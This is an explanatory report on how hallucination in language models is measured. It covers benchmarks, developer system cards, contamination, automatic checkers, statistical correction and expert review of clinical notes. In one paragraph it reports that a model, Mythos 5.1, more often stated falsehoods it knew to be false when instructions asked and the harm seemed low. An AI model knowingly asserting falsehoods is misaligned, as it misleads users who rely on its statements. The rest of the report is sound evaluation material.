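To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. An automatic judge with web access looked up the cited source and checked whether it supported the claim. Its verdicts mostly agreed with those of two human annotators. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so for those the judge looked for packages, functions or arguments that do not exist, and counted the whole answer as a hallucination if it found one. The headline rate gives the four subjects equal weight, so it combines the share of hallucinated claims in law, research and medicine with the share of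 hallucinated answers in coding.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. The effect of search varied widely by subject. It cut the model's rate on medical questions from 85.6% to 29.2%, but the rate on coding questions rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search halved the coding rate and slightly raised the legal rate, from 33.5% to 35.6%. A deployer who adds search because of the average improvement could find that it doesn't help in their own subject.

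#### Wrong references and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the cited work doesn't exist or its details are wrong. It can also fail when the work is real and correctly cited but does not contain the claim. The published figures for research questions make it possible to separate the two:

| Configuration | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
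|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

The middle column is the total minus the wrong references. Search removed most of the wrong references in both models. It halved the unsupported claims in Opus 4.5 but left them almost unchanged in GPT-5.2, where nearly half of all claims still cited a real work that did not support them. These errors are harder to catch because the link opens and the title looks relevant.

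Part of the problem is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited more encyclopedic sources, and Fan and colleagues think this explains the difference between the two models. A tester who checked only whether links worked would have missed most of the remaining errors in both models.

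#### Later turns and more reasoning

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. These repeated references are direct evidence that errors carry over, but they probably don't explain the whole rise, because follow-up questions that ask for more detail may also be harder. In coding, the rate fell over the turns because the conversations narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

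Reasoning reduced hallucination in OpenAI's models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 28.8% at the low setting. More reasoning did not always help, as the rate rose to 33.5% at medium before falling to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning model.

Even if the error rate per claim stays the same, the number of errors per answer can also grow if longer answers contain more claims. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. HalluHard does not measure this increase in errors because it samples a fixed number of claims from each answer. It also gives a model no credit for declining to answer, since a response with no claims adds nothing to the count of errors or the count of claims.

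Larger and newer models did better. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all without search or added reasoning. These models date from 2025, and the best current ones are much stronger on closed-book tests. They may not have improved as much here, because a model can recall more facts without reading its sources more carefully.

### What developers publish about their own models

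Developers describe a new model's tests and known faults in a document called a system card. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access marked the answers, as AIgazine reports. The card compares three generations:

| Model, with reasoning | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
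| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

AIgazine describes the change as a reduction of 30 to 40%. Compared with GPT-5.1, the reduction was 47% for claims and 34% for answers. Compared with GPT-5, it was only 27% and 21%, because GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5. Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer matters even more than which model is used as the baseline. The rate per claim was 0.8%, but an answer contains many claims, and about one answer in 17 had a major error.

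Anthropic's main tests use closed-book questions without search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an internal set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. The page reports that the model got 60.1% right on 100Q-Hard and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Anthropic's preferred measure is right answers minus wrong ones.

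Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. It was also more likely to state something false despite having the right answer when the standing instructions asked for this and the harm seemed low. A closed-book test would not detect this fault, because the model would answer correctly under ordinary instructions. The fault matters to deployers because they write the standing instructions.

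Google built its own benchmark of factual accuracy, FACTS, and a Google model ranked first when the results were published. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* treats this as a reason for scepticism, since a company can favour its own models when it designs a test. Google reduced the risk by keeping some questions private, drawing on outside sources, documenting its method and accepting models from other companies. These precautions make it harder to tune a model to the test, but Google still decides which kinds of factual error the test covers.

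A buyer cannot rank the three companies from their own figures. OpenAI's 0.8% is a share of claims in everyday conversations, and Anthropic's 27% is a share of difficult questions, so the gap is mostly due to the different questions. An outside test such as AA-Omniscience is a better guide because it gives every model the same questions. In the last results for its first edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 43. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the current edition.

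A worse result on these tests does not seem to stop a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 despite its slightly lower net score, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5 on both measures in the later comparison. This may be reasonable, since a model that is slightly worse at factual recall can be better at many other tasks. But deployers should not assume that a released model has met a minimum standard for hallucination.

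### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. SimpleQA has reached this point for systems with web search. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1% right, while an estimated 3% or so of the questions are faulty, so errors in the test could account for more than half of the shortfall from 100%. Without search, the same questions still distinguished between the models of late 2025, as the scores in Kalai and colleagues' consistency experiment show.

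Long answers are not always harder to get right. On LongFact, which tests detailed answers on topics that the web covers well, the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates of around 1% even without browsing. Rates are higher for subjects that lack a Wikipedia page, which is one reason HalluHard includes little-cited papers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Testers respond by replacing the questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped general knowledge, mathematics and coding tests from version 4.0 of its index and added AA-Omniscience. Less than a year after publishing AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis had to revise it too, removing questions that had become too easy, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones, for a total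 of 3,000.

Most models scored lower on the new edition although the models had not changed. Scores from the two editions are therefore not comparable, and a chart that joined them would show a decline that never happened. If testers replace easy questions and keep the ones that good models fail, a high hallucination rate is partly a result of that selection and is a poor guide to how often the model errs on ordinary questions.

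### Leaked questions

Test questions can end up in a model's training text, a problem called contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for it in MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for each of 513 questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained much of the question's wording together with the right answer.

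They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions so that they described a key person or thing without naming it. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. In a third experiment, they hid one of the wrong options and asked the models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time. This is hard to do without having seen the question, though some options are short enough to guess.

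The study's finding of signs of memorisation on 72.5% of questions is much less convincing, because it also counts questions where a model restored a single missing word. A reader who had never seen the exam could often do that from the rest of the sentence. The rewritten questions add a step of reasoning, so greater difficulty may explain some of the seven-point fall. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, close to chance with four options, and never matched a hidden word or option exactly. That looks more like a fault in reading its answers than evidence about memorisation. The study provides good evidence of some contamination but does not establish how much it raised the scores.

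Closed-book hallucination tests rely on facts that are rare in the training text. When a test leaks, each copy of a question and its answer on the web makes that fact less rare. A later model may then answer the question correctly but still guess about similar facts that no test includes.

Keeping questions private is the usual defence against leaks. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published with the first edition, released a new public sample, and compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions. It reports a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Because it made the comparison when the new edition launched, the close match mainly shows that the public sample was representative. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, a leak is the likely explanation.

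### Tests drawn from real usage

Developers have a reasonable case for testing with prompts like those their users write. HalluHard's questions come from specialist sources, and Artificial Analysis selects its questions for difficulty, so neither set resembles ordinary chatbot use. That is probably the main reason GPT-5.2 made false claims 0.8% of the time on ChatGPT-like prompts but had a hallucination rate of 38.2% on HalluHard with search and reasoning. A test based on real usage gives the most weight to common requests and can run with the product's usual search tools.

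It can also treat cautious answers more fairly. AA-Omniscience counts a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer. A model that says it thinks the figure is 28.0 but isn't sure is marked wrong, just like one that states 28.0 as fact. Many users would find the first reply more useful, or at least less harmful.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect test prompts that come from private conversations or imitate them, so they have to trust the developer's selection and its automatic judge. An average over everyday requests can also hide a high error rate in a small group, such as questions about drug doses. And if a developer builds a test from prompts on which an older model hallucinated, a newer model will tend to look better even if it is no more reliable overall, because some of the older model's failures were bad luck.

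A deployer's users differ from both groups. Hospital pharmacy staff, for example, ask different questions from ChatGPT's users, and most of their questions are not on an exam of obscure facts. Performance also varies by field. In Artificial Analysis' 2025 results, the leading models in the six fields of AA-Omniscience came from three different developers. The deployer's specialists can write questions that test a model on what its users ask in their field.

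Closed-book results are somewhat relevant even to a product that supplies documents. Artificial Analysis argues that a model needs background knowledge to search well, since it has to recognise an acronym before it can search for the right thing. It also suggests that a model that has less knowledge but rarely guesses may suit products with search tools. Its example in 2025 was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. These figures imply that the model got about 22% of all questions wrong, more than it got right, so a deployer would need to confirm that it uses the documents when it can't answer from memory.

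Before relying on a score, the deployer should check that it was measured on the configuration they plan to use. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on HalluHard's legal questions ranged from 25.7% to 46.4% depending only on the reasoning setting. Some of the answers may also come from a different model than the one named. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the system sent 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to an older model, Opus 4.8.

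## Testing the automatic checkers

Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check the claims in ten answers about academic research, according to Fan and colleagues. Their HalluHard benchmark has far more claims to check, so they use a program, as most people who run large tests do. The program's mistakes affect the published hallucination rate.

Marking a short answer against a known correct one is fairly easy, but marking a long answer without an answer key is harder. Some checkers look for a source that supports each claim. Others work without a source and look for signs of uncertainty, usually by giving the model the same question several times.

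### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most researchers who check long answers use SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which came with the LongFact test. Fan and colleagues built their own judge because SAFE reads only the short snippets a search engine shows under each result.

Both programs first use a language model to extract the atomic claims from an answer. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "he moved there in 1990" needs a name and a place. HalluHard's extractor keeps a claim only if the answer cites a source for it, and it skips statements of doubt.

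The checkers then look for evidence. SAFE runs five searches for each claim, writing a query and reading the snippets each time. HalluHard's judge uses the same search service but stops once it has enough evidence, or after five rounds.

SAFE then decides from the snippets alone whether the claim is supported. HalluHard's judge opens the sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF. It divides their text into blocks and keeps only the most relevant, up to about 1,500 words, so it can still miss a passage, as a product's own search can.

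HalluHard's judge checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated, and partial support counts as no support. If the checks are inconclusive, the judge passes the claim to a model that can search the web.

One claim cited a review article about leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, as a source for their effect on a rare decay. The snippets showed only that the article was a general review, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported. HalluHard's judge opened the article and found the relevant passage. Snippets can also cause the opposite mistake if an ambiguous phrase seems to confirm a false claim. Agreement among several pages is not always reassuring either, because they may all derive from one article, as Huang points out.

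### How often the judges agree with people

Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the two students' consensus labels:

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

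All three judges were better at checking references than at checking support, which is also where most of the hallucinations on HalluHard occur.

The sample was only about 120 claims from ten answers in one subject. The gap between SAFE and HalluHard's judge on support is six or seven claims. The 87.9% would have a margin of error of about six points either way even if the claims were independent, and claims from the same answer are not. Missing context explained about half the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong. In the rest, the two differed in how strictly they read the wording. Opening the full text plausibly helps, but this comparison can't show by how much.

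The judge wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others. It rejected a correctly identified physics article because the answer gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, so some of the "wrong references" in HalluHard's results may be small errors rather than invented papers. Another claim cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to guide struggling learners with questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the samples were not in the book, but the students accepted it as a fair paraphrase. The students also disagreed with each other, mainly about how closely a claim must follow its source, so a deployer should settle that standard before measuring any checker against it.

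In law, one person reviewed 100 of the automatic judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of its decisions on references and 86% of its decisions on support. The automatic judge had rejected a real appeals court case because it could not confirm the page numbers. It had also accepted a claim that turned a ruling about the product name "Fish-Fri" into a general rule about puns in trademarks.

Asking people to review a checker's verdicts is a weaker test than asking them to label claims without seeing the verdicts, because a verdict can sway the reviewer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines models that recommend items missing from a shop's or film site's catalogue, had this problem because its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. A comparison of two sets of labels found close agreement, but it had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

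### Checking an answer without a source

A model's answers to the same question should vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea in a checker that needs only the model's text. The checker generates 20 more answers to the same request, then prompts a language model to judge whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. A "yes" scores 0 and a "no" scores 1, and the average is the sentence's warning score, so a sentence that 18 of the 20 new answers fail to support scores 0.9.

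SelfCheckGPT tested its method on 1,908 human-labelled sentences from 238 short encyclopedic biographies written by GPT-3. The method ranked false sentences above true ones better than the model's own word probabilities did. But 73% of the sentences contained an error, so a checker that flagged every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. Current models make far fewer errors on such subjects, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of a checker's warnings are false alarms.

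Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the disagreement more precisely. Their program samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

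semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers in one group. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and the correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose six of ten answers are G12C, three are G12D and one is another protein. The entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. With ten answers, it can range from 0, if they all match, to 2.30, if they all differ.

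A system that withheld every answer with entropy above 0.5 would withhold this one, even though the most common answer is right. If all ten answers were G12D, which is wrong, the entropy would be 0, the same as if all ten were right, so the system would not catch the error.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning can cause errors. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the program treated them as different and raised a false alarm.

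A long answer needs an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model extract the claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the program measured how much those answers and the original claim disagreed.

### Errors that repeat

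Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover errors that a model makes consistently, such as those learned from false statements in the training text. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found such errors in Llama 3 8B, which gave identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that kept the same meaning in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Scores can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little and these errors by definition do not, so the errors can look safer. Semantic entropy was bound to fail a test built this way, but other methods also did worse on these errors. Asking the model whether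 its own answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75. The model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it, a weakness that Huang also notes.

In two families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many that repeated. If that trend continues in today's best models, sampling will catch a smaller share of their errors.

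A second model may help catch errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B kept getting wrong in the same way. Tan and colleagues improved detection by reading the second model's hidden states. A deployer could more simply ask a model from another developer the same question, but would have to test how well that works.

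### Confident errors and expressed doubt

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that researchers have been mixing up different things under one name. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in other words, with other instructions and with different amounts of randomness, never adding a hint. They then sort the questions into three groups:

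- **Semantic illusion:** at least one attempt gives the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
- **Confabulation:** every attempt is wrong, and the model never expresses doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt is right, but the model expresses doubt at least once. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.

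"Confabulation" is a confusing term here because Farquhar and colleagues, again including Gal, use it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. If a model sometimes names the right target for sotorasib, its wrong answers are confabulations in their sense but semantic illusions in the newer one. Plainer names are "recoverable errors" for errors that some rephrasing corrects and "persistent errors" for errors that no rephrasing corrects. Sampling can still detect a persistent error if the wrong answer varies, as when a model gives a different wrong birthday at every attempt.

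Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted text unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted inconsistency. Only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Fifteen percent of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tried rephrasing the question. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

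Kim and colleagues labeled each question by trying 30 paraphrases of it, combined with several instructions and five settings for randomness. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but not the reverse, so the count of persistent errors is an upper limit on what the model cannot recall. However, when a question has few plausible answers, hundreds of attempts may include a lucky guess that makes an error look recoverable. For a typical recoverable error, only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer in Gemma 3 12B and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B.

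They then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on these two models. The methods' original authors ran the experiments, and the methods received only the original question. The table gives averages for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT. For the second set of rows, the labelling also included an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

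| Labelling | Group | Share of wrongly answered questions | Average warning score | Missed | Corrected, of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invitation | Persistent error | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% | 3.9% |
| No invitation | Recoverable error | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| No invitation | Expressed doubt | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0% |
| With invitation | Persistent error | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% | 2.2% |
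| With invitation | Recoverable error | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| With invitation | Expressed doubt | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% | 0.4% |

Under both labellings, the methods gave their highest warning scores to expressed doubt and missed it least often. Kim and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly measure doubt and that a detector can look good just by flagging it. A benchmark that counts those flags as successes will overrate the detector, and a product that treats flagged doubt as hallucination will penalize a model for honestly expressing uncertainty.

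The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The labels apply to whole questions, and a question goes into the doubt group if the model expressed doubt in any attempt, so the answer given to the detectors may have been confidently wrong. Inviting the model to express doubt moved most persistent errors into this group without changing the original answers, so a detector that flagged one of those answers may have caught a real hallucination. Miss rates also varied greatly between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, and the 50.4% average is based on the 4% of questions where the model never expressed doubt, even when invited to. Still, users are least likely to notice these errors, and the average detector missed half of them.

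The gap is clearer in correction. The uncertainty methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and almost none of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of persistent errors. A deployer can use these labels to choose a repair. If any of ten rephrasings of a failed question produces the right answer, changing the prompt may be enough, but if none does, the deployer probably needs to supply a document.

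Quirks in how benchmarks are built can also inflate published detection scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 methods on 12 open models and found that such quirks in popular benchmarks explained much of the reported progress. A simple comparison of text similarity got nearly perfect scores without looking inside the model. Once they controlled for these quirks, most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on hidden states and labelled examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives theoretical support for using labelled examples, especially of errors. It proves that detection from correct examples alone is as hard as a learning problem long known to be intractable in general, but that examples labelled as wrong make reliable detection possible.

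### Correcting a rate for the checker's errors

Human labels can also correct a hallucination rate that an imperfect checker has produced. Suppose a product makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are hallucinated. The checker flags 80% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
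| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The checker reports a rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. If the developer halves the true rate to 5%, the reported rate falls only to 13.5%, so a 50% reduction looks like one of about 21%. With a true rate of 50%, the same checker would report 45%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect judges generally overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this checker, the two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of one in three.

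Let H be the true hallucination rate, R the reported rate, S the share of hallucinated claims that the checker flags, and F the share of sound claims that it flags. Then

R = S × H + F × (1 − H)

and solving for H gives

H = (R − F) / (S − F)

In the example, H = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

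S and F have to be estimated from claims that people have labelled. Suppose specialists label 100 hallucinated claims and 100 sound ones, and the checker flagged 80 of the hallucinated claims and 10 of the sound ones. The corrected rate is 10%, but Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 17%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because sound claims are much more common. Their method therefore starts with about ten labels of each kind, then assigns the remaining labels to whichever kind narrows the interval most. Labelling 900 sound claims instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 6% to 15%.

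For a single test, ignoring the checker can be better. If the specialists labelled 200 randomly chosen claims and found 20 hallucinated, the interval would also be about 6% to 15%, with far less work. The correction is worth the work when the same labels are used for many test runs or models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this reuse assumes the checker makes errors at the same rates on every model.

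The same study combines the two sources with a method called PPI++. It starts with the hallucination rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the checker's rates on the whole test and on that sample. Suppose people find that 11% of the sample is hallucinated, while the checker flags 19% of the sample and 17% of the whole test. The sample probably has a slightly higher hallucination rate than the whole test, so the method lowers the estimate. With half weight on the checker, the estimate is 0.11 + 0.5 × (0.17 − 0.19), or 10%. The weight depends on how much the checker reduces the uncertainty. The answers that people label have to come from the model under test.

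*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* shows that the correction can be useful but can also fail. On catalogues of Amazon products, it changed the estimated rates but not the order of the catalogues. On a film catalogue, the labelled sample contained only three titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero, which is impossible for a rate. The correction is also unreliable when a checker flags sound claims almost as often as hallucinated ones, because dividing by S − F, which is then close to zero, magnifies every small error.

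An agreement rate is not enough to make this correction, because it does not separate false alarms from misses. In the recommender study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only four points. HalluHard reports 87.9% agreement for its judge, and a 29.6% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with search on research questions. If the judge was wrong about 12% of the claims behind that 29.6%, the true rate could in principle be anywhere from about 18% to 42%, though the judge's errors went both ways and probably cancelled in part. Anyone who validates a checker should therefore publish its false alarm and miss rates separately for each subject. Even then, the correction assumes the human labels are correct, and HalluHard's two student labellers disagreed about support on 7.5% of the claims.

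## Expert review: what specialists catch and miss

Specialists usually supply the human labels used to correct the hallucination rate measured by a checker, but they miss errors too. Before release, they can do three separate jobs: write the test questions and decide which answers are acceptable, mark the system's answers, and try to make the system fail. A hospital that brings in a doctor only to mark answers may discover too late that the test was unsuitable.

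### Writing the questions and acceptable answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis for their paper *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions, such as whether mesalamine would help a patient's ulcerative colitis, and a physician only answered them. A program then gave each human and model answer 12 scores, including a total hallucination score, where higher is worse.

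On voting, the consultant scored 9.2 and the model 11.0, where lower is better. On medicine, the physician scored considerably worse than the model. In the published averages for voting, the total is almost exactly a measure of how many factual claims an answer makes minus a measure of how much evidence it refers to. Neither measures whether a claim is true. The physician scored badly because he made many claims and cited nothing. He told the researchers he would cite "med school" if he had to, but he had left out citations because doctors do not cite sources to patients.

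Norman and colleagues conclude that specialists must take part from the start. Their case study supports a narrower point, because the scoring failed rather than the questions, and they did not compare a medical test that involved specialists early with one that involved them late. But a doctor who had helped design the test could have warned them that counting citations made no sense.

Other scores measured how closely an answer's wording matched the expert's. On one, which runs from 0 to 1, the model got 0.16 on voting, and the consultant got 1 because the program compared his answers with themselves. A correct answer in different words scores poorly on these measures, so specialists should list the points that an answer must contain and the claims that would make it wrong. The list is short where the law fixes the answer, as with voter registration. A diagnosis may remain uncertain until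 test results arrive, so specialists may have to accept several possibilities and reject a confident choice of one.

Specialists can also write unrealistic questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without a lawyer describe their problems in everyday words and often believe popular myths about the law. According to the paper, the most likely and most worrying outcome is that the model accepts the user's mistaken premise and builds its answer on it. A lawyer who phrases every question correctly would never test for this, so the test set needs wording from real enquiries.

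Norman and colleagues respond to objections to expert-written tests. One objection is that the tests are misguided because hallucinations do little harm, can never be eliminated, or will be solved with general-purpose tests. They reply that people who use a model as a cheap substitute for an expert are the least able to notice its errors. Another objection is cost, since specialists often charge several hundred dollars an hour. They reply that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that the questions remain useful when a new model replaces the old one. This reply is more convincing for a developer than for a deployer, who has no training budget to compare the cost with and whose test answers go out of date whenever a policy changes.

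Norman and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in tests, because a rival could use any test they published. This counts against the last objection, that competition will produce good tests anyway. They want tests to be shared openly instead, but published questions can leak into training data, a problem they do not address.

### Marking answers

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check every sentence of notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. The study included 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 consultations. Two doctors read each note, labelled as a hallucination any sentence that the transcript did not support, and looked for relevant statements that the note had left out. An error was major if it could change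 the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Share | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Average number of notes per major error | 5.4 | 1.6 |

A note has about 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% meant a major hallucination about once every five notes. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%), but major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. A reviewer who looks only for invented statements would therefore miss most of the major errors.

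Marking also showed how changes to the system affected its errors. With new style rules and an instruction to write "unknown" where information was missing, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The drop in hallucinations could easily be chance. Another change seemed sensible but made the notes worse. When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, the notes had 25 major hallucinations. The doctors found this before any patient was affected.

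Notes that clinicians wrote from the same kind of transcript had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product used these prompts. They paid the doctors £5 per note but did not report how often two doctors agreed or how long a note took.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) tried a quicker method during a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Software listened to real visits and drafted notes for 31 physicians. Participating physicians rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%. They judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error of some kind that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the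 patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, excluding time spent reading the note. The method is quick because the physicians had been present at the visit and needed no transcript, but they had to rely on memory, typically about four hours later. Each note had only one rater, so Taylor and colleagues could not measure agreement between raters. The 11.5% is a share of notes, so it does not conflict with Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, which is a share of sentences.

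#### Where reviewers disagree

Simple agreement between reviewers means little when errors are rare. If two doctors each flagged 1.5% of sentences at random, they would still agree on about 97% of them, almost always because neither had flagged the sentence. Kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance.

Reviewers agree more when they have a definite source to check against. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, experts decided whether a model's warnings about prescriptions were hallucinations, such as drug interactions that the package insert did not mention. They found hallucinations in 42 of 213 prescription reviews, with a kappa of 0.86. After the researchers supplied the model with drug information, the experts found hallucinations in 10, with a kappa of 0.81. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor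 in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, by contrast, two reviewers who rated the general quality of rehabilitation reports reached a kappa of only 0.35.

Much disagreement is about whether inferences count as hallucinations. One model summarised phone calls between doctors about transferring heart attack patients. It inferred from one patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis that the patient had a brain condition that liver disease can cause, though nobody on the call had mentioned that diagnosis. The raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* labelled such inferences hallucinations, although they did not report them as inaccurate. The rehabilitation study put inferences in a separate category, classing 9.0% of phrases as hallucinations and 19.7% as deductions. Its hallucination rate would have been about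 29% if it had counted both. A deployer has to choose a rule, with examples, before marking begins.

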